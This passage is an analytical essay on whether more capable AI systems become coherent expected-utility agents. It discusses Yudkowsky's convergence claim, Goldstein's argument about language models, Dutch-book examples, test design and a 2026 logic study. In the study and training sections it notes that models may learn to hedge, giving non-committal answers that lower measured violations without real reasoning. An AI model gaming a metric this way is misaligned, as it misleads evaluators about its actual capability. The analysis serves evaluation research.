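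Yudkowsky himself lists several exceptions. Some inconsistencies may do no damage, and some kinds of training may overlook a particular form of incoherence. Developers might also build a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a lot of computing power and preventing it from modifying itself. Finally, there may be a better alternative to probability theory and decision theory that nobody has discovered. He therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced agents turned out to be incoherent.

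*Contra "Strong Coherence"* argues that no human or animal is strongly coherent and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce strongly coherent systems. Humans show that general intelligence doesn't require ideal agency, but they are weaker evidence about systems that people can retrain whenever they find a serious mistake.

### Are language models exploitable by design?

In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that training can't make language models fully coherent. A language model calculates the probability of each possible continuation of a text, then outputs the most likely one or picks one at random, weighted by probability. An ideal agent chooses the action with the highest expected value, and Goldstein argues that choosing text by its probability can't reproduce this.

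His example involves two events, A and B, that can't both happen. The model gives some weight to each of three hypotheses about their probabilities:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

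Each hypothesis is coherent, and so is their weighted average, which a careful person would give. But the most likely answer to "How probable is A or B?" is 30 percent, because two hypotheses with a combined weight of 0.6 both give that figure. Suppose the model trades $100 tickets at prices that match its answers. An opponent sells the model a ticket on A for $30 and one on B for $40, then buys one on "A or B" from it for $30. The payouts cancel out, and the model loses $40 whatever happens.

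Preferences can fail in the same way. Suppose the model gives weight 0.4 to the ranking A, B, C, and 0.2 to each of B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. The rankings that put A above B have a combined weight of 0.6, as do those that put B above C and those that put C above A. A model that always gives the most likely answer therefore has circular preferences. The same paradox can arise when three voters choose by majority. If the model instead picked the answer for each pair independently at random according to these weights, its choices would form a circle about 28 percent of the time.

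The word "never" in Goldstein's title is too strong. If one hypothesis has more than half the weight, the most likely answer to every question comes from that hypothesis, so the answers are coherent. Goldstein expects the weights to stay spread out because training text varies and training penalizes extreme predictions. But a model that reasons before answering can write down the three hypotheses and calculate the average, which makes "21 percent" by far its most likely answer. Developers also train models to give useful answers, not only to predict text, and stronger models have become more decisive in preference tests.

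Goldstein considers three responses to his argument:

- **The agent may exist only within a conversation.** If a model can see that it gave A 30 percent and B 40 percent, it can answer 70 percent for "A or B." Goldstein accepts that a very powerful model could be coherent in this way. Each new conversation might then create a new agent with its own preferences.
- **The model may have coherent beliefs inside it that its answers don't express.** Researchers have found internal signals that track whether a statement is true. Goldstein replies that beliefs guide action by combining with desires, whereas these signals affect the output only by making some text more likely.
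- **The model could adjust the probabilities of its answers to make them fit together.** Having said no to A and no to B, for example, it could become certain of no to "A or B." But this would make it worse at predicting text in which people accept "A or B."

The first response is the most important for testing because it predicts a large difference between questions asked together and questions asked separately. Andrews and Sarkar found this difference in stock forecasts, where asking about all the events in one query removed almost all the incoherence. A tester should therefore compare answers across conversations to learn whether the underlying model is becoming an ideal agent, and within a single project to learn about an agent working on it for a long time.

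### Coherence to a weaker observer

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that advanced agents will be perfectly coherent, because that would take too much computation. Suppose someone asks an agent for the probability that a mathematical statement is true, and it answers 0.3. They then ask for the probability that this statement and a second one are both true. The second statement suggests a proof of the first that the agent hadn't thought of, so it answers 0.5. The two answers are inconsistent, because a conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts, but the agent never held both opinions at once.

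He claims that people won't be able to predict large violations in advance, because an agent can easily find any violation simple enough for a person to foresee, and a large one is worth removing. This claim requires only that an agent look coherent to observers weaker than itself.

Appearing coherent to people is a much weaker standard than ideal agency. As with logical induction, the standard depends on how capable the observer is. A stronger AI might find violations everywhere in an agent that looks flawless to people. Violations could therefore fall to zero on tests that people write at a fixed level of difficulty, even if a stronger observer would still find many.

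The claim is also about whether people can predict a model's contradictions, which few coherence tests measure. A computer search through thousands of answers can find a contradiction that nobody foresaw. A direct test would ask people to write down in advance which questions will make a model contradict itself, and then check. If Yudkowsky is right, their predictions should get worse with each generation of models, until they are no better than chance. Giving the predictors an AI assistant as strong as the model would make this a capability-matched test, for which his claim implies no definite result.

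### What rival explanations predict

At least four explanations could account for a fall in violations on existing tests:

- **General convergence:** more capable systems have a stronger tendency toward coherence, even on problems that are hard for them.
- **Familiar competence:** models are coherent on problems they have mastered, and each generation has mastered more of them.
- **Consistency training:** developers reward models for giving consistent answers, so the models learn to do so on problems like those in training.
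- **Growing disorder:** models become less coherent on tasks at the limit of their ability as those tasks get harder, even while they improve on easy ones.

An invented example shows why fixed tests can't easily distinguish familiar competence, general convergence and growing disorder. Suppose a model violates an axiom in 10 percent of its answers when the questions are exactly at the limit of its ability, and this rate falls tenfold for each step by which its ability exceeds the questions' difficulty. Under familiar competence, the rate depends only on this gap between ability and difficulty. Under general convergence, each step in capability also halves the rate at any given gap, while under growing disorder each step doubles it. The table shows the violations of three models, each one step more capable than the last.

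| Test | Explanation | Weakest model | Middle model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed difficulty | General convergence | 10% | 0.5% | 0.025% |
| Fixed difficulty | Familiar competence | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Fixed difficulty | Growing disorder | 10% | 2% | 0.4% |
| Matched to capability | General convergence | 10% | 5% | 2.5% |
| Matched to capability | Familiar competence | 10% | 10% | 10% |
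| Matched to capability | Growing disorder | 10% | 20% | 40% |

On the fixed test, violations fall by at least 96 percent under all three explanations. The strongest model's expected number of violations in 200 answers is 0.05, 0.2 or 0.8, so a perfect score would be unsurprising under any of them. On the matched test, violations fall, stay level or quadruple, depending on the explanation.

Consistency training isn't in the table because its effect depends on what the developers rewarded. If they rewarded following the tested rules at every level of difficulty, the results of the matched test would look just like general convergence. To tell the effect of training from general convergence, the tester needs rules and question formats that weren't used in the training.

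A flat trend in violations on matched tests would count against a separate tendency toward coherence, but it wouldn't mean that stronger systems are harmless or easy to exploit. People might still be unable to find any of those systems' violations. A falling trend would be much better evidence for general convergence, especially if it held across probabilities, preferences and plans.

### One task and many tasks

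Ideal agency requires the same utility function across all tasks, so a model can be perfectly consistent within each of several tasks and still not be an ideal agent. Suppose a model always pays $10 to save its user ten minutes when booking travel, but always spends ten minutes of the user's time to save $2 when shopping. Each policy is consistent on its own, but together they cost the user $8 and save no time. Testing the model only on travel booking would not reveal this problem, however hard the bookings were.

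The number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of tasks. With 5 tasks there are 10 pairs, and with 50 there are 1,225. If each pair had a 1 percent chance of conflict, the average number of conflicts would rise from 0.1 to about 12, even though the model was no less consistent on any pair. A more capable model may therefore have more exploitable conflicts simply because people use it for more things.

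A tester could measure convergence by estimating how each new generation of a model trades time against money, or risk against reward, in every task it can do, including those that earlier generations couldn't. If models are converging in general, these estimates should agree more closely with each generation, even as the range of tasks expands. If models are only becoming competent at familiar tasks, the estimates should agree within well-practiced tasks, but not necessarily between them.

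### Avoiding contradictions by avoiding answers

A score can also improve because a model stops committing itself. *Coherence Under Commitment* (Mohammad and Hasan, 2026) tested this on 204 logic problems. For each problem, a model read some premises and a conclusion, then answered two yes-or-no questions: whether the premises imply the conclusion, and whether they imply its negation.

Let p and q be the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" on the two questions. Since consistent premises can't imply both a statement and its negation, the violation is

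v = max(0, p + q − 1)

A model that gives yes a probability of 0.9 on both questions has a violation of 0.8. One that gives yes a probability of 0.05 both times has no violation, but it hasn't drawn a conclusion either. In a Dutch book test, the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to 1, so a low total is also a mistake. Here, saying no twice is correct if the premises don't settle the matter, as was the case in 62 of the 204 problems.

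The team counted a prediction as definite if either probability was at least 0.60 and exceeded the other by at least 0.10.

| Model | Definite predictions | Correct overall | Average violation | Problems with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 79.4% | 34.3% | 0.698 | 100% |
| Phi-2 | 41.7% | 44.1% | 0.195 | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 30.9% | 40.2% | 0.166 | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 7.4% | 38.2% | 0.025 | 6.4% |

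Qwen2.5 3B is by far the best model if judged by violations alone, but it made a definite prediction on only 15 problems and got 12 of those right. It made none on more than nine in ten problems of every type, including those with a definite answer. A program that always answered "uncertain" would have no violations and get 30.4 percent of the problems right.

The two Qwen models show how this could distort a trend. The larger model's average violation was 85 percent lower than the smaller model's, but its accuracy was also two points lower. Someone who saw only the violations would report that coherence improves with size. The pattern didn't hold for Llama 3.1 8B, the largest model tested, which made definite predictions on 39.6 percent of the problems and had an average violation of 0.131.

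Mohammad and Hasan propose that testers also report p + q as a "commitment score," together with the share of definite predictions and their accuracy. The commitment score isn't enough alone, because TinyLlama gets the highest one by tending to answer yes to both questions. The four models ranked in the same order on a second set of logic problems.

The reported trade-off between coherence and commitment follows partly from the formula, which gives a violation of zero whenever p + q is at most 1. A model that correctly gave one question a probability of 1 and the other a probability of 0 would be fully committed and fully coherent, so better models need not trade one for the other. A more useful correction would count definite predictions only on the 142 problems that have a definite answer, and report how many were right.

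Preference tests need a similar check, so testers should record how often a model has a clear preference as well as how often its preferences conflict.

### Training for consistency

If developers train a model to avoid contradictions and it then contradicts itself less, they have shown that training can produce coherence, but not that coherence comes with capability. Similarly, if a school drills its pupils on spelling, their test scores are weak evidence that spelling improves naturally with age.

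Suppose a small model without consistency training violates an axiom on 10 percent of questions, and a large model with the training violates it on 2 percent. This comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from size. The large model might also have violated the axiom on 10 percent of questions without the training, in which case size alone made no difference. To isolate the effect of size, a developer would have to train both sizes with and without the consistency reward and compare all four models.

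If direct training reliably makes AI systems coherent, that supports the version of the convergence claim that says future systems will be coherent for whatever reason. Yudkowsky counts programmers who notice wasteful behavior among the pressures that make agents coherent. But the success of direct training is weak evidence for the stronger claim that coherence arises whether or not anyone trains for it.

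The training could also teach models to hedge instead of reason. Mohammad and Hasan warn that larger models may learn to do this if the reward penalizes contradictions but not a lack of definite answers. Similarly, when Dragonevskiy trained models against a betting opponent, half of the runs ended in uninformative answers.

A good way to test whether the training has a general effect is to reward consistency on some rules and measure it on others. For example, developers could reward a model when its probabilities for an event and its opposite add up to 1, then check whether its conditional probabilities also become more coherent. They would also need to check accuracy and the share of definite answers. If the improvement carried over to new rules and harder problems, the model would have learned more than how to format its answers.

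### Coherence and the choice of goal

The convergence argument leaves open which goals capable systems will have. The economist Caplan quoted Yudkowsky's view that intelligence "can be directed toward any compact goal." Caplan agreed that AI systems are not automatically nice, but thought the rest of the statement had too much jargon to judge.

Gustafsson likewise treats expected utility as a requirement on the structure of preferences. He notes that giving away money isn't irrational for someone who doesn't prefer having more of it. The traveler who spends $150 on three taxis in a circle loses only if the rides themselves have no value, so someone who enjoys riding in taxis may have spent the money well.

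A tester can explain away almost any inconsistency by inventing a suitable desire. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the tester could say it values A differently depending on the alternative. Gustafsson blocks this by treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires indifference between them. In practice, the tester has to decide beforehand which differences between outcomes may count, or the model can never fail the test.

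Even a test with strict rules can't show whether a model's goals are good, because a model that reversed all its preferences would satisfy the four axioms just as well.
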